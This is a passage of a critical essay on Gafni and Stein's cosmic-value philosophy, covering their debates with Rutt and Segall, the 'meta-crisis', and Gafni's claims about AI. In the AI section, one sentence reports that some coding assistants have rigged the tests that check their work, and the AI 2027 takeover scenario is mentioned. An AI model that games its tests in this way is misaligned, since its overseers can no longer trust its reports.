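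Gafni takes from Luria the idea of clarifying a desire, which means separating it from surface wants. The eye of value is therefore a trained perception, like a musician's ear for a flat note. An electronic tuner can confirm what the musician hears, but no similar device exists for value. As a substitute, Wilber proposed in his earlier work that anyone who doubts what contemplatives report should take up the practice, look for themselves, and compare results with others who have done the same.

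That would be a fair test if contemplatives agreed, but they disagree about desire. Many Buddhists report that craving fades with practice and that no lasting self remains. Gafni finds that desire underlies everything and that the self is irreducibly unique. He told Segall that traditions which try to move beyond the self confuse uniqueness with separateness. He may be right, but he is using his own conclusion to decide whose experience counts as clarified.

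He also demonstrated the method to Segall. He asked what the word "awareness" does in the body, answered "Not much", and took this as a sign that the true self must consist of desire as well as awareness. A Buddhist monk could try the same test and get a different result, or reply that the purpose of Buddhist practice is to calm bodily excitement.

Frank Visser, who wrote a book on Wilber and founded the website Integral World, has long argued that biologists can explain evolution without Wilber's Eros. In *A Philosophical Assessment of the 42 Propositions*, an essay he published jointly with ChatGPT, he asks what would settle the disagreement between people who find a universe of Eros in their inner experience and people who find a tragic and absurd one. Temple could answer that the second group has not finished clarifying, but that group could say the same of Temple.

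### The need to be intended

Gafni's boldest use of the method starts from what he calls the six core needs of Eros: to be intended, recognized, chosen, desired, adored and needed. He told Segall that his need to be intended is "disclosing my being welcome in the universe".

C. S. Lewis argued for heaven in a similar way. He reasoned that babies feel hunger and there is food, and ducklings want to swim and there is water, so a desire that nothing on earth satisfies suggests that we were made for another world. Hunger does indicate that food exists, because it evolved in animals that had food to find. The need to be wanted probably evolved similarly, among children whose survival depended on adults who wanted them. It is therefore good evidence that people can want one another, but it isn't evidence that the universe wants anyone. Nor does feeling the need guarantee that a person is wanted,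 since a child whom nobody planned or wanted feels it as strongly as any other.

The wish never to die seems at least as deep as the wish to be intended. Gafni could say that it too is truthful and that death is not the end. He could also say that it is unclarified, but then he needs evidence other than the wish itself. He has such evidence about death, since everyone can see that people die, but there is no outside evidence about the universe's intentions against which he could check the wish to be intended.

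### Whether what lasts is valued

Stein reaches the same sense of welcome without supposing that anyone planned us. He told Segall that human beings are here because the universe valued them, and concluded, "Therefore I completely belong." He again extends natural selection to the whole universe, assuming that to select something is to value it. On that assumption, the universe values whatever lasts, including us.

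The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "select". A breeder who selects a pigeon prefers it to other pigeons. Darwin borrowed the word for a process in which nobody prefers anything, and in later editions of *On the Origin of Species* he admitted that "natural selection", taken literally, was a false term. He compared it to the chemists' phrase "elective affinities", since an acid does not choose the base it combines with. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, urged him to replace the phrase because readers kept imagining a chooser. Stein told Rutt that he does not imagine a chooser, but without one, nothing supports the step from "selected" to "valued".

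If two chemists agree about which molecules last in a warm pond and why, they will make the same predictions even if only one of them thinks the pond values those molecules. Visser makes a similar objection in *Debunking Gafni & Stein's CosmoErotic Humanism*, a piece he published with the chatbot Grok. He argues that "selected" before life means only what persists under physical constraints. Stein says that evolution has always selected for integrity, from physical structures up to human relationships, but his example uses the word in two senses. A bridge has integrity if it holds together and a person has it if they are honest, but some very dishonest regimes have held together for centuries.

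If the argument worked, it would help Stein answer the philosopher Sharon Street. She argued in 2006 that evolution shaped our moral feelings to help us survive and reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched moral truths independent of us. Stein could reply that there is no coincidence, because evolution selects what is truly valuable. But he would then have to accept that everything evolution selects is valuable. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and natural selection has favored this behavior because it makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner.

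### Proposition Thirty-seven and the naturalistic fallacy

G. E. Moore coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for the mistake of defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He observed that we can always sensibly ask whether a more evolved thing is good, which we could not do if "good" meant "more evolved." Most people now use the term for inferring what ought to be from what is. David Hume had questioned that step in the eighteenth century, and the example of the lions shows why it is unsafe.

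Temple's Proposition Thirty-seven holds that anthro-ontology and evolving First Principles take us beyond this fallacy. The doctrine denies that there are value-free facts to start from. Since First Principles are also aims, a full description of the universe already contains some oughts. This avoids Hume's objection, because nobody is deriving an ought from premises that lack one, but the whole argument then depends on the claim that reality contains oughts.

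Visser, in an essay written with ChatGPT, complains that Temple asserts this claim without arguing for it. That is a little unfair, since anthro-ontology is meant to be the argument, but it is circular. Desire is supposed to be a reliable guide to value because the universe is full of value, and we are supposed to know that the universe is full of value through our desire. Gafni could reply that we can't prove our senses reliable without using them either. But we regularly catch our senses' mistakes by using them. For example, a stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and a bridge built on bad measurements can fall down.

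Proposition Thirty-six sets the method apart from natural law, the tradition associated with Thomas Aquinas in which people reason from human nature to what is good for them. But anthro-ontology shares a difficulty with natural law. Human nature includes cruelty as well as kindness, so anyone who looks to it for guidance must already have some idea which parts to follow.

Even if the universe had aims, we would still have to ask whether we should share them. In an 1893 lecture on evolution and ethics, the biologist T. H. Huxley argued that moral progress depends on fighting the cosmic process instead of imitating it. If Temple is right that the process is loving, Huxley was wrong about its character, but he was still right that we have to judge it before we follow it.

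### The debate with Jim Rutt

Rutt regards patterns and processes as no less real than atoms, so he is not the kind of reductive materialist Gafni and Stein usually oppose. In the debate on The Jim Rutt Show, he compared consciousness to digestion, which is also a biological process rather than a thing one could point to in the body. He thinks consciousness evolved in animals, with rudimentary forms in creatures such as frogs. Each new layer of complexity brings rules that make no sense at lower layers. Sexual attraction, for example, did not exist before sex. He also argued that attention, unlike chemistry, is optional. A person can ignore a call from upstairs, but the same chemicals under the same conditions always react the same way.

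Gafni replied that he does not think electrons attend to one another as people do. He sees both continuity and discontinuity between the levels, with sex as a late form of an attraction that had existed for billions of years. Rutt eventually granted that a thin enough category, things that move toward each other, could include both an electron meeting a proton and a couple meeting at a disco. Continuity in this thin sense is real, but it also includes a falling stone, so Rutt conceded little. Only a thicker sense that includes desire would extend value to particles, and Rutt had not accepted that.

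They came closest to a direct test when Rutt asked what value consisted of in organic chemistry before life began. Stein answered that whatever lasted there revealed the value implicit in it, and that the general movement was toward life. Rutt thought the outcome could have been different. Life on Earth uses right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, and the mirror image would probably have worked as well. He also pointed to the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and to well-adapted populations that die out through bad luck. Gafni said that this limited range of routes to life was just what he meant by a field of value. But any chemist can accept that there is a range of possible reactions without believing in value. Stein preferred to speak of a grammar, which shapes a conversation without deciding where it goes. But English grammar allows lies as readily as truths, so the comparison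 may work against him.

Gafni and Stein offered more of an argument about morality. Rutt holds that people make their values together, within limits set by human nature and by what keeps a group cooperating. In his view, families whose members lie to each other break up and raise fewer children. He said he would kill for some of his convictions, and that they came from his family, his neighborhood and his ape ancestry. Gafni thought it would be crazy to kill for something made up, and concluded that Rutt must be perceiving real value. But soldiers kill and die for countries they know people created.

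Stein gave a stronger reply, citing Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who found that children's moral reasoning develops through stages in a fixed order. Stein argued that moral learning is no more arbitrary than learning to build a bridge, because in both cases reality resists our mistakes. John Snarey's 1985 review of research on Kohlberg's stages in 27 cultural settings supported the earlier stages but found the highest ones missing in traditional village societies. The earlier stages also fit Rutt's view, since people everywhere face similar problems in living together.

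But Rutt's account is also incomplete, because it explains why people condemn lying but not whether they are right to. He named the Aztecs as a people whose way of life would horrify us, but he could say only that their values are not ours. Stein can say that human sacrifice was wrong and that those who practiced it were mistaken, which is closer to what most people believe. This is an advantage of moral realism, but many philosophers are moral realists without believing that electrons have desires.

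### Living "as if" value were real

Segall accepts far more of the doctrine than Rutt does, and he and Gafni disagreed mainly about how firmly to hold it. Segall ended an essay on Temple's book by inviting readers "to live as if value is real". Gafni objected to the words "as if", which he considered a symptom of postmodern fear. He wanted to hold "the radical certainty that value is real" while remaining uncertain about why people suffer.

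Segall answered that the phrase was an invitation to skeptical readers, not his own position. He also suggested that perhaps "living as if value were real makes value real", which goes further than an invitation. In his view, people not only find value but also help to maintain it by imagining it and acting on it.

Stein was reminded of William James, who defended belief in God partly by its good effects on believers, and said that Peirce would have rejected that defense. Segall pointed to a late essay in which Peirce asked for an argument for God that people could live by, and recommended "musement", a free play of thought, as the way to reach it. Both have a point, because Peirce valued musement, but as a source of hypotheses that the inquirer must then test.

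In James's best examples, belief helps to create the fact. If someone treats a stranger as a friend, the stranger may become one. Some human values seem to work this way, since promises would bind nobody if people stopped treating them as binding. But nothing anyone does now could have given an electron a desire 13 billion years ago, so Segall's suggestion cannot support the doctrine's claims about the cosmos.

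Segall also cited Whitehead's remark that it matters more for a proposition to be interesting than to be true. Gafni thought that "interesting" was still too close to "as if" and preferred "alluring". Whitehead added that a true proposition is more likely to be interesting than a false one, a qualification that would help either Segall or Gafni.

Gafni's objection has some practical merit. Someone who only acts as if cruelty were wrong may stop doing so when it requires sacrifice, and Stein asked in the same conversation what people would be willing to die for. A society might therefore do better if its members were certain that value is real, whether or not they had good grounds for that certainty.

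## How the metaphysics is meant to answer civilizational risk

Gafni and Stein think that far more than one society's success depends on a belief in real value. In the introduction to the 2024 book, Temple predicts that unless value returns to the center of culture, humanity will probably see "the end of life as we know it" within two generations.

Temple uses the word "meta-crisis" for the linked ecological, technological and political dangers of the present, and traces them to the mistaken belief that people invent values. Temple argues that scientists and philosophers have taught this for two centuries, along with the idea that only what physics describes is real. Temple's main example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose bestselling books treat values as useful fictions. If a tree is worth only what its timber will fetch, someone will cut it down when the price is high enough. In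 Temple's view, a culture that believes values are invented can't act together to protect anything, because its members don't agree on what they ought to protect.

Gafni calls this condition a "global intimacy disorder". In *Toward A New Story*, the podcaster Aubrey Marcus (2022) quotes him calling it the root cause of the meta-crisis. Gafni told Marcus that people can enjoy lamb chops from an animal that spent its life in a cage because they have split the lamb out of their "circle of intimacy". The Temple podcast has since added a "Planetary Attention Disorder", an inability to connect which it attributes to technology disrupting people's attention.

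The lamb is a good example because farmers would treat it better if more people cared about it. But other dangers persist even among people who do care. A fishing crew may love the sea and still overfish it, because other boats will take whatever it leaves and the crews have no way to trust each other to stop.

Temple's own account of history also makes it hard to blame modern ideas for civilizational risk. Temple writes that civilization has been heading toward this point "since the first plow" and that people have consumed the Earth's resources at exponential rates for millennia. For most of that time, nearly everyone believed that value was real.

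### Three kinds of death

Gafni and Stein call the present moment the "second shock of existence". The first shock is that each person will die, and the second is that humanity could die out. Temple describes three ways the human story could end.

The first is the "death of Gaia", the collapse of the biosphere. Temple thinks that humanity may cross several ecological tipping points within about a generation, leading to dead oceans, spreading deserts and the end of seasonal rhythms. Climate scientists also warn of tipping points, such as the loss of the great ice sheets, but these would not end the seasons, which come from the tilt of the Earth's axis.

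The second is the death of humanity, through nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or AI. Gafni cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Gafni told Marcus that Ord had "crunched the numbers", but Ord offers the figure as a rough personal estimate. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each.

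The third danger is the "death of our humanity", in which people survive but no longer govern themselves. Temple calls the system that would bring this about TechnoFeudalism. Gafni described it to Marcus as a world of "upgraded algorithms, and downgraded human beings", in which companies constantly test which sequence of content gets the response they want from each user. In *Value Cracked Open* (Temple, 2026), a podcast conversation with Gafni, Stein compares this to exploiting an appetite for sugar. A mammal in the jungle does well to eat all the sugar it can find, but the same appetite does harm in New York, where sugar is everywhere. A recommendation algorithm similarly feeds people what they respond to, which distorts what they want. Ord also counts a permanent, inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so including this danger is not eccentric.

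On The Jim Rutt Show, Stein named the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the computer scientist Alex Pentland as people who think society can be engineered much as chemists control a reaction. He asked how anyone could object to that while also believing that the universe is meaningless. Rutt replied that complex systems are too chaotic to calculate, and that the project is probably also an ethical mistake. His first objection is weaker than he thinks, since a company does not have to predict the whole of society to keep one person watching videos until 3 a.m. But his second does not depend on cosmic Eros. A follower of Kant would say that manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's ability to reason.

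### Why the authors start with stories

Temple divides society into three layers: infrastructure (technology and the built environment), social structure (laws, governments and business models) and superstructure (worldviews, stories and values). Gafni told Segall that new laws and technical measures, such as finding bioweapons in wastewater more efficiently, are both necessary, but that neither can solve the meta-crisis. He said that "only some version of superstructure will work."

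An endnote credits the model to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and its terms to the American anthropologist Marvin Harris. Harris used these layers to argue nearly the opposite. In *Cultural Materialism* (1979), he held that how people produce food and energy and regulate their numbers largely determines their institutions, which largely determine their beliefs. He meant this as a strong probability, and he allowed that beliefs have some influence in return. In his best-known example, he argued that Hindus came to hold cows sacred because Indian farmers needed oxen to pull plows and dung to burn, and a family that ate its cattle in a drought could not farm when the rains came back. If he was right, a new story will not achieve much until people live differently.

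Temple justifies the reversal by appealing to Habermas, whose theory the endnote calls "non-reductive". Habermas thought that economic problems can throw a society into crisis, but that the society overcomes the crisis only if its members have already learned new moral ideas they can build into institutions. This makes ideas essential, but it does not make them the "root cause of society's formation", as Temple claims. Temple also describes the three layers as "mutually interdependent and continually co-arising", which makes it hard to see why any one of them should be the root.

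The abolition of slavery is better evidence for Gafni, who told Marcus that it happened because people told a new story. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when Caribbean sugar was still profitable, after a long campaign led by Quakers and evangelicals. Harris's theory doesn't explain that very well. But the campaigners won by changing the law, and many of their opponents shared their Christian story and used the Bible to defend slavery.

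The Renaissance, his favorite precedent, supports his argument less well. He told Marcus that Leonardo da Vinci and others saw that they could not heal every village of the Black Death, so they set about replacing the broken stories of the old world. But the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, more than a century before Leonardo was born. Plague kept returning for centuries, and one of the more useful responses was a change in social structure, the quarantine law that Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) introduced in 1377.

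### From coordination to a shared story

Gafni gave Segall the argument that connects these dangers to the metaphysics:

1. Every existential risk is a global problem, so it needs global coordination.
2. Coordination requires resonance.
3. Resonance requires coherence.
4. Coherence requires intimacy.
5. Intimacy requires a shared Story of Value.
6. So humanity has no chance without a shared Story of Value.

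The first step is mostly right, though solving a global problem does not always require everyone's help. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an agreement among them would remove most of the danger of nuclear war.

Gafni seems to use "resonance" to mean that people respond to the same concerns. Countries need some resonance, because they will not act together against a danger that only one of them sees, but they need very little. The United States and the Soviet Union shared little besides a fear of nuclear war, yet in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

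The version of the argument that Marcus quoted in 2022 omits coherence and goes straight from resonance to intimacy. On the Temple podcast in 2026, Gafni said that intimacy and coherence are "almost the same word". If so, the fourth step adds almost nothing, and the third has to show that people who respond to the same concerns must already be intimate. In Temple's equation, intimacy includes a shared identity, mutual feeling and a common purpose. But drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road without any mutual feeling.

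For the fifth step, Gafni relied on his work with couples, with whom he discusses shared values first. That is sensible for a marriage, but a mother and a newborn are intimate before the baby has any values to share. Gafni and Stein should agree, since they use attachment theory to show how deep the need for intimacy goes.

Intimacy doesn't guarantee coordination either. In the days before the First World War, the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar, cousins and fellow Christians, exchanged telegrams in English signed "Willy" and "Nicky". Their countries were at war within the week. Segall raised a similar problem in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were fighting. He thought the two societies were trying to protect rather similar values, and asked what was blocking the resonance. Gafni answered that the Iranian government funds death cults. That may explain the war, but the explanation relies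 on the actions of a government, which is part of the social structure.

### What the Montreal Protocol shows

The best evidence against the argument is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the treaty two years later. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified it, including communist states, Islamic republics and Catholic monarchies. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

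None of this required a shared account of the universe. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and from 1990 offered them money to switch. Chemical companies also found substitutes.

Gafni could reply that these governments did share a value, since they all thought that skin cancer was bad, but this would imply that humanity already has enough shared value to coordinate and does not need a new story to supply it. A better reply would be that the ozone problem was easy to solve, because a few companies made the gases and replacing them was cheap. Climate change is much harder, and countries have made slower progress on it. Yet the main difference is the cost, and a government that believes deeply in the value of the Earth may still prefer that other governments pay to protect it.

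A shared story probably does help, because people who trust each other need less policing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had managed common land for centuries without ruining it. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The villagers shared a church and a way of life, but they also had an official who could fine anyone who sent too many.

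### Agreement for different reasons

Gafni and Stein favor federations of what Temple calls "strong, individuated nation-states and religions" over a world government or a uniform world culture. Temple warns that "homogenized globalism" would make totalitarianism possible. The preference for federations follows from the intimacy equation, in which union requires otherness. Each nation and religion would play its own instrument in what Temple calls a Unique Self Symphony, with a shared story as the "context for our diversity".

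The American philosopher John Rawls also wanted unity without uniformity, but he thought that people could have it without sharing a story. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with very different religions and philosophies can accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because nobody should have power over another person's mind. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and distinguished it from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. He was writing about democratic societies, but the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported a similar agreement between countries in the 1940s, when people of opposed beliefs agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

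Stein doubts that agreement of this kind is strong enough. He told Segall that the West is ruled by an unacknowledged religion, a materialist transhumanism whose followers hope to upload their minds into enormous data centers. He thinks no secular ideology can beat it and that "the only answer is religion." But Rawls did not ask anyone to leave religion behind. In an overlapping consensus, believers support the common principles because of their faith, which should make their support more durable.

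A single metaphysics would be harder to agree on. Gafni told Segall that nobody can get through to Islamists without taking Islamic theology seriously, and he named two medieval schools, the Mu'tazilites and the Ash'arites. This is good advice, but those schools disagreed about the basis of value, which is what he wants everyone to agree on. The Mu'tazilites held that acts are good or bad in themselves, while the Ash'arites held that God's commands and prohibitions make them so. Gafni's view that value is built into the universe is closer to the Mu'tazilites' position, but Ash'arite theology became dominant in much of the Sunni world. Many Buddhists would also hesitate to accept a shared metaphysics in which desire is sacred.

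Temple's comparison of shared value to a grammar suggests a looser kind of agreement, since people who share a grammar can say opposite things. If Temple means only this, the position is close to Rawls's. But a shared grammar would not settle what humanity ought to do. On the Temple podcast, Gafni said that a shared Field of Value takes people in the abortion debate "from polarization to paradox". They might well argue more kindly, but legislators would still have to decide how late in pregnancy to allow abortion.

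### A useful story and a true one

Even if humanity does need a shared story, it does not follow that the story of a universe driven by Eros is true. People lost at sea may need to believe that land is near in order to keep rowing, even when it is not.

Temple answers that a new Story of Value can't be useful unless it is true. If value were not real, Temple writes, such a story "would need to be an imposed fiction". Temple is right that few people would make sacrifices for a story they knew someone had invented to motivate them. This is why Temple needs the metaphysics to be true and not just inspiring, and why Gafni objected to living "as if" value were real.

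But the reply shows only that people would have to believe the story, and people have believed many false ones. Harari argues in *Sapiens* that large societies have always depended on shared fictions. He and Temple agree that stories hold societies together but disagree about whether any story of value is true. A story's success can't settle that disagreement, because both would expect a widely believed story to hold a society together.

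A human invention also doesn't have to be imposed. Everyone knows that people made up money and the rules of soccer, and nearly everyone uses them willingly. Believing that a story is true doesn't stop people from imposing it by force, since the inquisitors were certain that theirs was true. Temple's federation offers better protection against force because it would let a nation or a religion refuse.

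### What Gafni says about AI

In *Value Is a Feeling and Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Feel* (2025), Gafni applies the diagnosis to AI. He argues that to recognize value is to feel it, so AI cannot recognize value because it does not feel. He concludes that we can't rely on AI for answers that reflect what matters.

*AI* (2025), a reader's summary of the book, lists three waves of technology. Social media captured people's attention and sold their data. Chatbots then gave them the sense of talking to someone funny and attentive. In the third wave, AI agents serve as teachers, therapists, doctors and managers, and people even turn to them for love. Gafni fears that people will become unnecessary as workers and irrelevant to government, that machines will shape their desires, and that they will end up living in a global digital dictatorship. As with every other risk, his proposed remedy is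 global coordination through a shared Story of Value.

He also comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass human beings. Gafni argues that we have to align AI with human values but can't do so globally, because humanity no longer agrees on any. This is a real difficulty, but developers also have to make a system reliably pursue whatever goal they choose, and agreement about values wouldn't solve that problem. For example, some coding assistants have rigged the tests that check their work, even though everyone agrees they shouldn't.

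The first premise is doubtful too. A color-blind person can use an instrument to learn which apples are red, and a chatbot can usually tell a cruel act from a kind one. Gafni could reply that the chatbot sorts the acts without caring about them. That may be so, but a machine that sorted them correctly and always acted accordingly would be safe, and plenty of people with strong feelings are not. Stein has also said on the Temple podcast that value is "not some illegible, weird ephemeral feeling" but has a grammar, and language models have learned grammar better than anything else.

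The most practical proposal on the podcast is a "right to attention", which would make capturing people's attention a violation of their rights. Lawmakers could adopt it without holding any view about the cosmos, and it would again change the social structure first. In *The Existential Risk of Technology*, another book from 2025, Gafni argues that no technology is neutral, because each has some value or "anti-value" built in. The claim is plausible for an app designed to be hard to put down, and gives regulators something specific to look for.

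The claim that AI does not feel is harder for Gafni to defend than for most people, because he thinks particles feel. *Value Cracked Open* says that everything from quarks to mammals is a "script of desire", which is "precisely what artificial intelligence does not possess". When Stein remarked that AI seems as if it might start wanting things, Gafni replied that intelligence cut off from desire would be a Frankenstein. He did not explain how it could be cut off, given that computer chips are made of the same particles as everything else. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he had doubts about machine consciousness and moved on. Rutt thinks electrons feel nothing, but he chairs an institute that is trying to find out whether a machine can be conscious.

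Gafni and Stein could answer that a computer, like Whitehead's stone, feels nothing even if its particles do. But a network of chips that exchange signals and work toward one goal fits the intimacy equation at least as well as a company's sales department does. Gafni and Stein would need a rule for when feeling parts make up a feeling whole.

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole. Some very simple systems would therefore have a little experience, and ordinary digital computers would have almost none, however intelligent their software. But the theory also implies that the same software could come with much more experience on hardware with a different physical design. If Gafni adopted a rule like this, he could say only that today's AI doesn't feel, not that AI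 in general doesn't.
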